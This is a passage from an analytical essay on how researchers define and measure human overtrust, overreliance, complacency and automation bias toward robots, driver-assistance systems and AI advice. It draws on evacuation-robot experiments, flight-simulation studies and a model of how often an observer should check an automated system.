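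|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 | No |
| Underestimates the loss | 40 | 0.1 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Underestimates the chance | 100 | 0.04 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Underestimates both | 70 | 0.07 | 4.9 | 5 | Yes |
| Well informed and tolerant of risk | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 15 | Yes |

The evacuee who underestimates both makes two fairly modest mistakes. Either mistake alone would have left a perceived risk of 7, which is above the threshold, so a warning that corrected one of them would change this person's decision.

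The tolerant evacuee judges the risk correctly and accepts it, which may be reckless but isn't overtrust. All four people who follow the robot look the same to an onlooker, so a researcher could tell them apart only by asking what loss and what chance of failure each one expected. Asking about their attitudes to risk would also help, and Wagner and colleagues regret not measuring these before their experiments.

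The definition is less clear about some other combinations. An evacuee who puts the chance of failure at 0.06 perceives a risk of 6 and refuses to follow, so the mistake doesn't change the decision. Another might expect a loss of 200 and a failure chance of 0.05, and get the correct risk of 10 because the two errors cancel out. Since the definition requires the person to misunderstand the risk, this evacuee presumably doesn't overtrust the robot. But the mistaken belief about its reliability would still lead to a wrong estimate in any task where the evacuee knew the real loss from failure.

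### Comparison with the capability account

A fixed threshold implies that a person should demand more reliability as the stakes rise. With a threshold of 5, a person should accept a failure chance below 0.05 if they could lose 100, and below 0.5 if they could lose 10. People seem to behave roughly like this. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), participants who had little trust in a robot let it handle bottles but stepped in when it reached for a glass, while those with more trust let it continue.

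The capability account leaves out the stakes, so the two accounts disagree about several cases:

| Case | Trust beyond capability | Misjudged risk |
|---|---|---|
| Knows how often the system fails but underestimates the harm | No | Yes |
| Overestimates the system's reliability when a failure would cost nothing | Yes | No |
| Knows the success rate in each situation but underestimates how often hard ones arise | No, by Itoh's conditions | Yes |
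| Feels certain of a system that succeeds 9,999 times in 10,000 | Yes, by Itoh's conditions | Yes by the wording, but the error rarely matters |
| Knows the risk and accepts it | No | No |

A visitor with half an hour to spare might follow a guide robot to a meeting room, underestimating how often it gets lost. The capability account counts this as overtrust. The risk framework does not, because the visitor has too little to lose for the situation to call for trust. That seems right for this visit, but if the fire alarm goes off, the same overestimate of the robot's reliability will be dangerous.

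The risk framework also handles tiny errors better. If a cruise control fails once in 10,000 approaches and a failure is assigned a loss of 100, a driver who feels certain it will work underestimates the risk by 0.01. An error that small will almost never lead a person to accept a risk above their threshold. The definition as worded still counts it as overtrust, but a researcher can use the threshold to exclude it.

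The risk account is less convincing when a person is wrong only about the loss. Suppose that evacuees who choose their own route go wrong three times in ten, and the robot goes wrong one time in ten. If a wrong turn means a loss of 100, the robot lowers the risk from 30 to 10, a reduction of 20. An evacuee who thinks the loss is only 40 believes that the robot lowers the risk from 12 to 4, a reduction of 8, so they expect it to help less than it does. An evacuee who knows the loss but thinks the robot goes wrong four times in a hundred expects it to lower the risk from 30 to 4, a reduction of 26, which is more than it can deliver.

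If trust is the expectation that a system will reduce one's risk, only the evacuee who underestimates how likely the robot is to fail trusts it too much. The one who underestimates the loss is wrong about the danger of fire. The distinction may not matter much to an engineer who wants to prevent injuries, because both evacuees follow the robot when the risk exceeds their own threshold. But it does affect the remedy, since the first evacuee needs to learn about the robot and the second about smoke.

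### Risk compared with the alternative

An evacuee with a threshold of 5 should refuse to follow a robot whose real risk is 10 only if there is something better to do. The player in a trust fall can stay upright and lose nothing, but a person in a burning building has to go somewhere, and the other options may be worse than following the robot.

The outcome matrix contains the alternative, as $o_N$, but the formula for $R$ leaves it out. Some algebra puts it back. The average outcome of trusting is the good outcome minus the risk, $o_{T,M} - R$, so trusting beats the alternative on average when

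$$R < o_{T,M} - o_N$$

In the trust fall, the right-hand side is 10 − 0 = 10. Someone who cared only about the average outcome would therefore lean back at any risk below 10, so a player with a threshold of 5 is cautious.

The evacuee can use the same calculation. Suppose the evacuee's outcomes are also 10 for a correct route and −90 for a wrong one, and their guess would be wrong three times in ten. Guessing then has a risk of 30 and an average outcome of 10 − 30, or −20, so the evacuee should accept any robot whose risk is below 30. The robot's real risk is 10. An evacuee who underestimates it as 4 overtrusts the robot by the 2018 definition but is still right to follow it.

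If the evacuee remembers the way they came in and would go wrong only six times in a hundred, the risk of their own route is 6. The same mistaken estimate of 4 for the robot now leads them to choose the riskier option. An underestimate changes the decision when the alternative's risk lies between the robot's perceived risk and its real one. This condition is a better test of harmful overtrust than a fixed threshold, at least when every option is risky.

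Wagner and colleagues count a choice as trust only if the person recognises that they have an alternative. They also report that some people in their maze experiments kept using a robot they distrusted because it seemed better than no guidance at all. But their definition of overtrust depends only on whether the person has misjudged the robot's risk.

A person can also misjudge the alternatives to a robot. Borenstein and colleagues worry about parents who choose a robotic device for a sick or disabled child when equal or better options exist, because they assume that a robot must be better. Such parents might know exactly how often the device fails but undervalue the other treatments. The 2018 definition would not cover this mistake.

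Studies that interpret agreement with a robot as overtrust have a similar difficulty. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), participants decided what to do when a family healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory. They were more likely to side with the robot, and their most common explanation was that the person had misremembered or overlooked something. This happened whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency. The study concludes that users tend to overtrust robots, and rightly warns that a robot's wrong health advice could be life-threatening. But people misremember things, and a robot's records may be more accurate. Siding with the robot is overtrust only if participants think it more accurate than it is, so supporting the conclusion requires comparing their judgments with how often such robots and memories are right.

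In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), participants watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects. After each video, they bet money on either the robot or a coin toss, whose odds they knew. They first saw a success, one of five types of failure, or a failure followed by a success, and then two more successes. Successes restored the robot's perceived reliability after a failure, and a success right after a failure had the same effect as a success with no failure before it.

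If a bet on a robot pays the same as a bet on a coin toss, a person who chooses the robot presumably thinks it will succeed more than half the time. This gives a clear test for one kind of overtrust, which is betting on a robot that succeeds less than half the time. The test would not detect someone who expects a 95 per cent success rate from a robot that achieves 60 per cent, because the robot is the better bet at either rate.

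### Drivers who use up the safety margin

Drivers sometimes respond to a safety device by taking more risk, which researchers call risk compensation. It is one form of behavioural adaptation, which is any change in behaviour that follows a change to roads or vehicles and that the designers did not intend. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) cites a 1997 study which found that anti-lock brakes led drivers to follow other cars more closely.

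In interviews with 60 drivers in Australia whose cars had driver-assistance systems, one driver normally drove 10 km/h below the speed limit but set the adaptive cruise control at the limit, describing this as "a little bit faster, but still safe". Others followed the car in front more closely than usual to keep the system engaged. One said that her husband drove at about 120 km/h on rural roads with a limit of 100, knowing that the car had a collision alarm and automatic braking.

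Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios attribute such changes mainly to over-reliance and complacency, and describe how trust can grow into overtrust. That may be true of many drivers, but risk compensation doesn't require any mistake. Suppose a driver's risk without assistance is 4, again with invented numbers, and a new system halves it to 2. The driver then speeds up until the risk is back at 4. If the driver is right about the system, they have traded the extra safety for a shorter journey. Now suppose the system instead reduces the risk by only a quarter, to 3. The higher speed doubles it to 6, but the driver still believes it is 4, and so is both compensating and overtrusting.

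The 2017 wording could count both drivers as overtrusting, since each takes more risk because they expect the system to reduce it, and someone might judge that added risk to be too much. The 2018 definition counts only the driver who is wrong about the system. It is the better definition here because more information won't help a driver who already knows what the system does, though a speed limiter or a fine might.

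It is unclear from the interviews which kind of driver each person was. The one who drove at the speed limit may have been right that it was still safe. The husband overtrusted his car if he expected its brakes to prevent crashes they couldn't prevent at 120 km/h, but the only account of his reasoning is his wife's. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or slanted their answers, and that a single researcher did the coding. They also review studies that measured driving, which had mixed results. One from 2014 found no significant change in speed or following distance among drivers using adaptive cruise control.

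One interviewee shows how hard it can be to classify even a single person. This driver used adaptive cruise control when tired because it would probably react faster than they would, but admitted that they probably shouldn't have been driving at all. This may well be sound reasoning for choosing between driving tired with the system and without it, but it leaves out the option of not driving, which a tired driver usually has, unlike an evacuee. On another occasion, the same driver noticed a red light coming up and wondered why the car wasn't stopping, then realised there was no car in front for it to follow. At least briefly, they had expected something the system could not do.

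Risk compensation also raises the question of whose loss counts, because the 2018 definition does not specify who suffers the loss from a failure. A driver who speeds up may judge the danger to themselves correctly and find it acceptable, while people in other cars bear part of the risk without having accepted it. If the loss includes harm to other people, this driver can still underestimate the total risk, and so overtrust the car.

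## Overtrust as misplaced reliance

Many studies identify overtrust by behaviour, so that a person overtrusts a system if they rely on it when they shouldn't. They do this because researchers can watch what people do with a machine, but have to ask them what they believe about it. For example, a car's data recorder could show that someone drove at 120 km/h on a rural road, but not what they expected the automatic brakes to do.

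### Use as a stand-in for trust

The clearest case is the working definition by Ullrich and colleagues, under which anyone who "at least uses" a system for more than it can do overtrusts it. They treat the decision to use a system as a proxy for trust, and compare it with everyday acts such as buying food at a local bakery, taking a medicine or boarding a plane, which show trust even if people never think about it. Similarly, a driver who takes their hands off the wheel behaves as if the car could handle every situation, even if they would say otherwise in a questionnaire.

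With this approach, researchers don't have to ask people for probabilities they may not have. It also helps to classify accidents. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* used three language models to classify 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database. It counted a case as overreliance only if all three agreed that people had relied on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. A report is more likely to contain evidence of such reliance than an account of what the person believed. But an incident database leaves out people who relied on a system just as carelessly and came to no harm.

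Ullrich and colleagues admit that using a system doesn't always show trust in it. For example, a driver may be so used to a red warning light that they keep driving without considering whether the car still works as well as before. They call the decision to use a system a snapshot of a more complex interplay. In their own experiment, with a robot that fed a cat, they collected trust ratings and counted how often participants checked on the robot.

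The caveat matters more than they suggest, because if habit can produce the same behaviour as trust, the definition will include drivers who don't expect too much of the car. Correcting those drivers' beliefs won't change what they do. The words "at least uses" make the definition easy to apply only by dropping trust from it.

The everyday meanings of "trust" and "reliance" don't help to separate the two. Wacquez and colleagues quote a definition, still common in social robotics, of trust as a person's reliance on influential others not to act against that person's wellbeing. "Reliance" here seems to mean an expectation rather than an action, so two researchers can both equate trust with reliance and still study different things.

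### A wrong diagnosis or a wrong action

Inagaki (2011) distinguishes overtrust from overreliance in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*. Overtrust is a wrong diagnosis, in which the driver concludes that an assistance system is trustworthy when it isn't. Overreliance is a wrong choice of action, in which the driver decides to rely on the system because they overtrust it.

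Suppose four drivers approach a stopped queue in cars whose cruise control will not brake for it:

| Driver | Overtrust as a wrong diagnosis | Overreliance resting on overtrust | Overtrust as use beyond capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects the car to brake and leaves it to the car | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expects the car to brake but brakes anyway, out of habit | Yes | No | No |
| Knows the car won't brake but is looking at a phone | No | No | Yes |
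| Knows the car won't brake and brakes | No | No | No |

Someone who only watched the cars would miss the second driver's mistake, which could matter in other circumstances. Itoh points out that even a vigilant person may trust automation too much if they misunderstand what it can do. Inagaki's definitions do not account for the driver on the phone, who has plainly made a bad choice but shows neither overtrust nor overreliance.

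Inagaki describes each notion along two axes. For overtrust, one axis is the dimension of trust that the driver overrates. A driver may overrate performance by assuming that a system that has coped with everything so far will cope with anything. They may misjudge process, meaning how the system works, by supposing that the details don't matter and using it without reading the manual. Or they may overrate purpose, for example by assuming that something the car does must be necessary when they can't explain it.

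These are ways of reaching a wrong diagnosis, whereas Itoh's three conditions describe what the driver wrongly expects, so one driver can fit both lists. For example, a driver who has never seen the cruise control fail may overrate its performance and so expect it to brake harder than it can, which is a mistake about its range.

The other axis for overtrust is how often the driver can watch the system work. Drivers see adaptive cruise control working every day, so they can easily form a picture of what it does, and they naturally trust it. Inagaki thinks the danger comes when they meet a situation that looks familiar but differs slightly.

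The axes for overreliance are the benefit the driver expects from relying on the system and the time they would have to step in. Cruise control scores high on both. A driver who lets the car control its speed can stretch their legs after a stressful section of road or concentrate on finding the way, and can usually take over in time if the car does something unexpected.

In 2013 Itoh and Inagaki added a third axis to each notion. For overtrust it is the target object, or what the driver trusts, and for overreliance it is the type of action the driver selects. The type of action is useful because people can rely on a system by doing nothing. Inagaki discusses a roadside system that alerts drivers to cars hidden behind buildings at a junction. If it almost always alerts them when a car is coming, a driver will take silence to mean that the road is clear. Believing that the system never misses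 a car may be overtrust, and driving on because of the silence is then overreliance, although the driver followed no instruction.

Separating what people believe about a system from how they act on it also helps in interpreting surveys. *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, an evidence review published by the UK government, found that drivers had a limited understanding of what these systems can do and of their own responsibilities, which led to uncertainty and overestimation. This is evidence that drivers misjudge the systems, but it doesn't show how many of them act on those misjudgments.

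### Emergency braking

Inagaki used the framework to argue about the design of automatic emergency braking. When a car with this system approaches another vehicle too fast, it tightens the seat belt and warns the driver, then brakes by itself if the driver is late. In Japan at the time, such systems could only reduce the damage from a collision, not prevent it. Regulators feared that if the car performed every safety action itself, drivers would stop paying attention to the road.

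Restricting the system had a drawback, because many drivers do nothing before a crash. Japan's Institute for Traffic Accident Research and Data Analysis studied 359 head-on and rear-end collisions from 1993 to 2001 and found that 37.9 per cent of the drivers had neither braked nor steered.

The argument against the restriction starts from the fact that ordinary drivers hardly ever see emergency braking at work, so they can't form an accurate picture of it and may find it hard to trust. Inagaki concedes that people sometimes trust things without any evidence, and so considers a driver who does overtrust the system. Even this driver, Inagaki argues, would not overrely on it. The system acts for only a few seconds, which is too short for the driver to do anything useful with the attention they save, and if it behaves unexpectedly, they have no time to correct it. Inagaki concludes that nobody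 would risk their life to do something else in that time.

The point about time is weak. Drivers who overtrust the system don't see the danger. They don't expect to have to correct the system, so having no time to do so won't deter them. It would deter drivers who doubt the system, but they don't overtrust it.

The point about benefit is better, but it depends on when reliance begins. Inagaki counts only the seconds in which the car brakes. A driver who believes the car will always stop itself could benefit by starting to read messages twenty minutes before it brakes, or by driving faster for the whole journey. In Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios's Australian interviews, one driver described her husband doing something like the latter.

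Some experimental evidence also indicates that belief in emergency braking affects how people drive. In *Trusting Other Vehicles’ Automatic Emergency Braking Decreases Self-Protective Driving*, Kinosada, Kobayashi and Shinohara (2020) studied drivers close to vehicles with assistance systems. As the title indicates, drivers protected themselves less when they trusted the other vehicle to brake. This differs slightly from the behaviour Inagaki had in mind, because these drivers were relying on another vehicle's brakes. It does suggest that a system that acts for only a few seconds can change how people drive before it activates.

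Inagaki may still be right that emergency braking tempts drivers less than cruise control does, since the benefits of cruise control are immediate and constant. A task force of Japan's transport ministry accepted this argument and in 2011 revised the design guidelines to let manufacturers develop emergency braking to avoid collisions, provided the car braked as late as possible so that it didn't interfere with the driver. The decision seems sensible even if the argument is overstated. A system that saves inattentive drivers can be worth having even if it makes a few more drivers inattentive, as long as it prevents more harm than that added inattention causes.

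### Reliance without trust

Inagaki's definition of overreliance requires overtrust, so it excludes people who rely on a system too much while trusting it little. Evacuation experiments by Wagner and colleagues show how much people's reliance on a system can differ from their trust in it.

Participants recruited online used the arrow keys to move through a simulated maze. They first saw examples of how the robot had performed, then chose whether to have it guide them. After one maze and a short survey, they chose again for a different maze, where the robot guided them as well or as badly as before.

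In one version, participants received about $2 and could earn up to $1 more by getting out quickly. The researchers expected participants with a bad guide to report less trust in the robot and be less likely to follow it. Participants did report less trust, but they tended to keep following the robot, since even a bad guide seemed better than none.

In another version, the researchers presented the same task as an emergency and told participants that they would survive only if they found the exit in time. Participants were 15.1 per cent less likely to follow the robot from the start. After a single failure, decisions to follow it fell by 50 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in the version with a bonus, and this time the fall roughly matched participants' self-reported trust.

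Wagner and colleagues infer that people assess different types of loss differently. This is plausible, though nobody was in danger in either version, and participants in the emergency version were saving a character on a screen. The bonus may have been too small. Only 53 per cent of the participants asked about their motives named the bonus as the most important, and many of them therefore had little reason to abandon a poor guide. Being told to act as if in an emergency may also have made people think harder about the robot.

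People may infer how they felt from what they did, so the agreement between the measures in the emergency version may not show that the measures worked. In the later fire-alarm experiment with a physical robot, 81 per cent of participants indicated that following the robot meant they trusted it, and Wagner and colleagues suspect that they were reasoning backwards from their actions. If so, a questionnaire given afterwards is partly another measure of behaviour.

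The participants who kept following the robot for the bonus are a problem for the behavioural definition. Their choices don't show that they trusted it, since they reported that they didn't. They also may not have relied on it too much, because following a bad guide was the right choice if they would have wandered for longer on their own.

Studies of AI advice have found similar gaps. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) criticised AI systems for inventing facts, reasoning shallowly and being weak at mathematics. Yet they readily relied on these systems, which were always available and let them make mistakes in private. One explanation was "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". These findings come from interviews and think-aloud sessions, so they show what students described doing. Students who know an answer may be wrong might also check it, and then their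 heavy use isn't overreliance.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports that, after a conversation with an AI system, between 38 and 44 per cent of participants in each condition went from approving an expert's view to rejecting it. Of the dimensions of trust the researchers measured, only trust in the system's competence predicted reliance. The relationship was modest, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21, compared with 0.48 for the participant's opinion before the conversation. Trust matters here, but knowing how much someone trusts a system would not let a researcher predict their behaviour with much confidence. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite having reservations about the system that gave it.

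*Measuring and mitigating overreliance* lists other influences on reliance, including the wish to save time, reduce workload, avoid risks or find out what a system can do. It treats overreliance as a separate construct that covers accepting a wrong output and delegating a task when one should not. But it describes overreliance as typically unintentional, which fits badly with the driver who knows the limits of the cruise control and picks up a phone anyway.

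If overtrust is part of the definition of overreliance, researchers also have to find out what a person believed before they can call any act overreliance, and so they lose the main advantage of studying behaviour. Inagaki's narrow definition does keep attention on the mistaken belief, which a manual or training course can correct. But researchers can do that just as well by calling the act overreliance and then asking whether overtrust caused it. Ullrich and colleagues would then be defining overreliance, and overtrust would be one of its possible causes.

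### Scoring reliance

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found three ways of deciding which acts of reliance are mistaken. They call these the traditional view (used in ten studies), the appropriateness view (ten) and the dominance view (two).

The differences are easiest to see with numbers. Suppose an evacuee comes to 100 junctions, each with one corridor that leads out and one that doesn't. The evacuee's own guess would be right at 70 of them and the robot is right at 90. If their mistakes are unrelated, the junctions divide like this:

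| Evacuee's own guess | Robot's direction | Junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 63 |
| Wrong | Right | 27 |
| Right | Wrong | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 |

On the traditional view, a person overrelies whenever the advice is wrong and their final decision is wrong too. An evacuee who always follows the robot overrelies at all ten junctions where it is mistaken. An evacuee who ignores the robot still counts as overrelying at three of the ten, because their own guess happens to match the robot's. The main objection to the traditional view, which Raees and Papangelis take from Schemmer and colleagues, is that it can't distinguish relying on advice from agreeing with it by coincidence.

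Schemmer and colleagues' appropriateness view uses only the junctions where the evacuee and the robot disagree. At 27 of these, only the robot is right, and relative AI reliance is the share at which the evacuee switches to its choice. At 7, only the evacuee's first guess is right, and relative self-reliance is the share at which they keep it. An evacuee who always follows the robot scores 100 per cent on the first measure and zero on the second, and one who never follows it scores the reverse.

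The dominance view classifies decisions by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. Following the robot at the 27 junctions is "beneficial over-reliance" and following it at the 7 is "detrimental over-reliance". "Over-reliance" is an odd word for the beneficial case, because a person who gives up a wrong guess for a correct direction has not misplaced their reliance on the robot.

None of the three scores shows which evacuee made the better choice. An evacuee who always follows the robot reaches the right corridor 90 times, while one who always ignores it does so 70 times, so an evacuee who can't tell when the robot is wrong should follow it every time. Yet on the traditional view this evacuee overrelies at every opportunity, and on the appropriateness view they have no self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from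 incorrect advice and act on the difference. That describes an ideal user well, but an evacuee in a smoky corridor can fall short of it without making a mistaken decision.

The appropriateness and dominance scores also require an initial decision to compare with the final one. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants answered alone, saw the advice and could then change their answer. Drivers and evacuees don't report what they would have done without the machine. A researcher could estimate this from a separate group with no robot, but that would give the group's average, not the guess that a particular evacuee abandoned.

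*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* objects to measuring calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in the same way, and the maze experiments support this objection. If researchers had recorded only how many people followed the robot, they would have missed much of the fall in trust in the bonus version.

Both ideas also depend on somebody knowing the correct answer. In the paper's example, a hiker reaches a fork in thick fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to believe the tool about the distance, and a score based on whether the advice was correct would count the decision as appropriate reliance. The score would leave out whether the hiker should have waited for the fog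 to clear or turned back.

The paper limits this objection to problems whose goals or possible outcomes are partly unknown, and accepts that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. The driver's problem is usually well defined, because a car approaching a stopped queue has to brake or steer away and a researcher can check whether it did. The evacuee's problem often isn't, because although a researcher with a floor plan can say which exit is nearest to the robot, in a real fire nobody may know which corridor will be full of smoke in two minutes.

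## Complacency and automation bias

A person can rely on a machine too much without expecting too much of it. Human factors researchers call it complacency when the person stops checking the machine, and automation bias when the person follows it despite having better information. Writers often use both terms as synonyms for overtrust.

Complacency is a failure of attention in which a person checks an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes call for. A person with automation bias weighs evidence poorly, favouring a machine's output over other available information. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

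A driver who looks at the road only every half minute because the cruise control usually works is complacent. If the driver can see a stationary lorry but trusts a dashboard that shows a clear road, that is automation bias.

### Monitoring automation that never varies

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

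The researchers defined the routine's reliability as the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied. When participants only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied.

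The participants could spot the failures and missed them only when other work competed for their attention. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the effect to constant reliability, whether high or low. If people had simply trusted good automation too much, we would expect the problem mainly when reliability was high.

The researchers inferred complacency from the failures that participants missed, but they did not establish how often participants should have checked the system, which later became the main point of dispute.

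### Following the aid against the gauges

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They had to keep a symbol for their aircraft on a moving target with a joystick, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at 6 others. The researchers told participants that the aid could fail in both ways but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

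| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed (out of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed (out of 6) | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to ordinary events (out of 88) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all events (out of 100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one participant with the aid followed none of its wrong instructions, and 46 per cent followed five or six. Skitka's discussion reports 65 per cent accuracy for the aided group on the unannounced events, but the group missed an average of 2.44 out of 6, which is 59 per cent accuracy. The 65 per cent may be a mistake, since it is also the share of wrong instructions that participants followed.

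The 1999 abstract reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it. In Skitka's figures, this is true for the events the aid failed to announce, but the aided group did better across all 100 events. Someone who obeyed the aid and never looked at a gauge would have got 88 events right, which also beats the unaided average. Still, the aided group could have avoided all of these errors, because they had correct instruments on the same screen. Whether the aid was worth having depends on which events people mishandled, since in a real cockpit one of them could be fatal.

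On average, participants underestimated the aid. They estimated that it announced about 81 per cent of events and that about 82 per cent of its instructions were accurate, when both figures were 94 per cent. A person who believes that the gauges are always right and that the aid is wrong nearly one time in five has good reason to follow the gauges when the two disagree.

Trust may still have mattered to who made the errors. Skitka writes that participants who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and finds this somewhat contradictory. But the reported correlations seem to show the opposite, since participants who more often thought the aid gave wrong instructions made fewer omission errors (−0.35) and commission errors (−0.44). On this reading there is no contradiction, because people who trusted the aid less also followed it less. The cause is uncertain, though, because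 participants filled in the questionnaire afterwards, and anyone who had caught the aid's mistakes had good reason to rate it lower. Commission errors correlated more strongly (0.66) with the belief that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring.

A second experiment tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Prompts to verify each instruction, a second crew member, and training that told participants they must verify the aid's instructions all failed to reduce either kind of error. Only teaching participants about omission and commission errors helped. Those participants made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of a possible 6, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but just as many omission errors.

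### Attention as a common cause

Researchers at first studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on both and proposed that the two phenomena overlap, with attention central to each. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

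This explains omission errors well. Someone who isn't looking at a gauge will miss a reading in the red zone if the aid gives no warning, so the same lapse counts as complacency in one set of studies and automation bias in the other. It can also explain commission errors, if people follow the aid's instruction without looking at the instrument that contradicts it, or look without taking in what they see.

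But Skitka's results don't entirely fit a simple version of the idea. If the aid had let people move their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it did not improve significantly. The aided group also reported the same difficulty and effort as the unaided group. They may not have used the spare attention for anything in particular, or the aid may have led them to feel that someone else was responsible.

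Inattention also seems an incomplete explanation when a person is examining the contrary evidence itself. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong recommendations from a decision-support system made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms. A radiologist may look less carefully once the system has given an answer, or may study the image closely but give the system's opinion too much weight. A researcher would need to know what the radiologist looked at, and for how long, to tell the difference.

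### Checking as often as an optimal observer

In 2000 Moray and Inagaki argued that missing a failure does not prove that a person was complacent. A person with several tasks can't watch everything, so even someone who divides their attention optimally will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. To demonstrate complacency, a researcher has to show that the person checked less often than an optimal observer would have.

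A simple model with invented numbers makes the argument clearer. Suppose that an operator checks a gauge every $\tau$ seconds. Each check costs $c$, because it takes attention from other work. The automation misses $\lambda$ faults per second, and a fault costs $\ell$ for every second that the operator fails to notice it. On average a fault waits half an interval for the next check, so the total cost per second is

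$$C(\tau) = \frac{c}{\tau} + \frac{\lambda \ell \tau}{2}$$

Longer intervals reduce the cost of checking but increase the cost of delay. The total is lowest at

$$\tau^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda \ell}}$$

If a check costs 1, a second of delay costs 4 and the automation misses one fault every half hour, the rate of missed faults $\lambda$ is 1/1,800 per second and the optimal observer checks every 30 seconds. If an experimenter counts a fault as detected only when the operator notices it within 10 seconds, the optimal observer will detect about one fault in three and look careless. An operator who checks every two minutes will detect about one in twelve, and is complacent because they check less often than is optimal.

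If engineers improve the automation so that it misses only one fault every two hours, the best interval between checks doubles to 60 seconds, and the optimal observer detects one fault in six. People who miss a larger share of faults when the automation is better may therefore be monitoring it optimally.

The model also shows how overtrust can cause complacency. Suppose the automation misses a fault every half hour, but the operator thinks it does so every two hours. They will check every 60 seconds, which would be ideal if they were right, when they should check every 30. A clear account of the system's failures might correct their belief. It would not help an operator who knows the true rate but checks every 60 seconds because they are tired.

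By this standard, the 1993 experiments don't settle whether the participants were complacent. People detected failures well when they had only one task, but that doesn't show how much attention they should have given the system when they had three. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* comes closer to what Moray and Inagaki asked for, by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation. Applied to earlier data, the model gave higher penalties to participants who monitored constant, highly reliable automation than to other participants.

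In that model the optimal strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas in the formula above it depends on the number of faults the automation misses. The two must assign different values to errors and attention, so a researcher who calls someone complacent is also making a claim about those values. In a laboratory, the experimenter can set the values and tell participants what they are. After an accident, investigators have to guess them when they already know which gauge mattered.

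### Complacency as a label

Moray and Inagaki also had a moral objection to calling behaviour complacent. They write that it blames the operator for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations).

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) use complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation that passes for a scientific one. They argue that the word replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence could refute it, and that people easily apply it to situations it was never meant for. They would rather researchers study how people perform than speculate about their states of mind.

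Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, repeats an example of circular reasoning from the researcher John Flach, in which investigators say a crew lost track of what was happening because the crew was complacent. Their only evidence of the complacency is that the crew lost track.

Accident reports partly support the critics. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch examined accidents and near misses among track workers going back to 2005, and classified 75 per cent of them under "complacency and over familiarity". In one near miss, near Doncaster in 2015, which involved no automation, a team had walked back along the line without incident while trains were running, so after lunch they assumed they could do it again. They agreed that they had been complacent, but the explanation is complete without that word, because the uneventful walk had led them to underestimate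 the danger.

Gemma Innes-Jones, whose 2012 paper Aerossurance discusses, recommends asking whether a person failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it, instead of calling the behaviour "complacency". This distinction is more useful to an investigator because the two cases need different remedies. Wagner and colleagues' risk framework makes the same distinction between an evacuee who misjudges a robot and one who tolerates danger.

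UXmatters' *Designing for Doubt* (2026) extends the term "complacency" to people who work with AI tools, and defines it as a loss of vigilance and engagement as trust in an automated system grows. Its main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The example is an odd fit because the crew did not overlook an autopilot failure. The autopilot handed control back to them, and according to UXmatters they weren't mentally ready to fly. Being out of practice is a real danger of automation, but it can affect even a pilot who checks the instruments as often as an optimal observer would.

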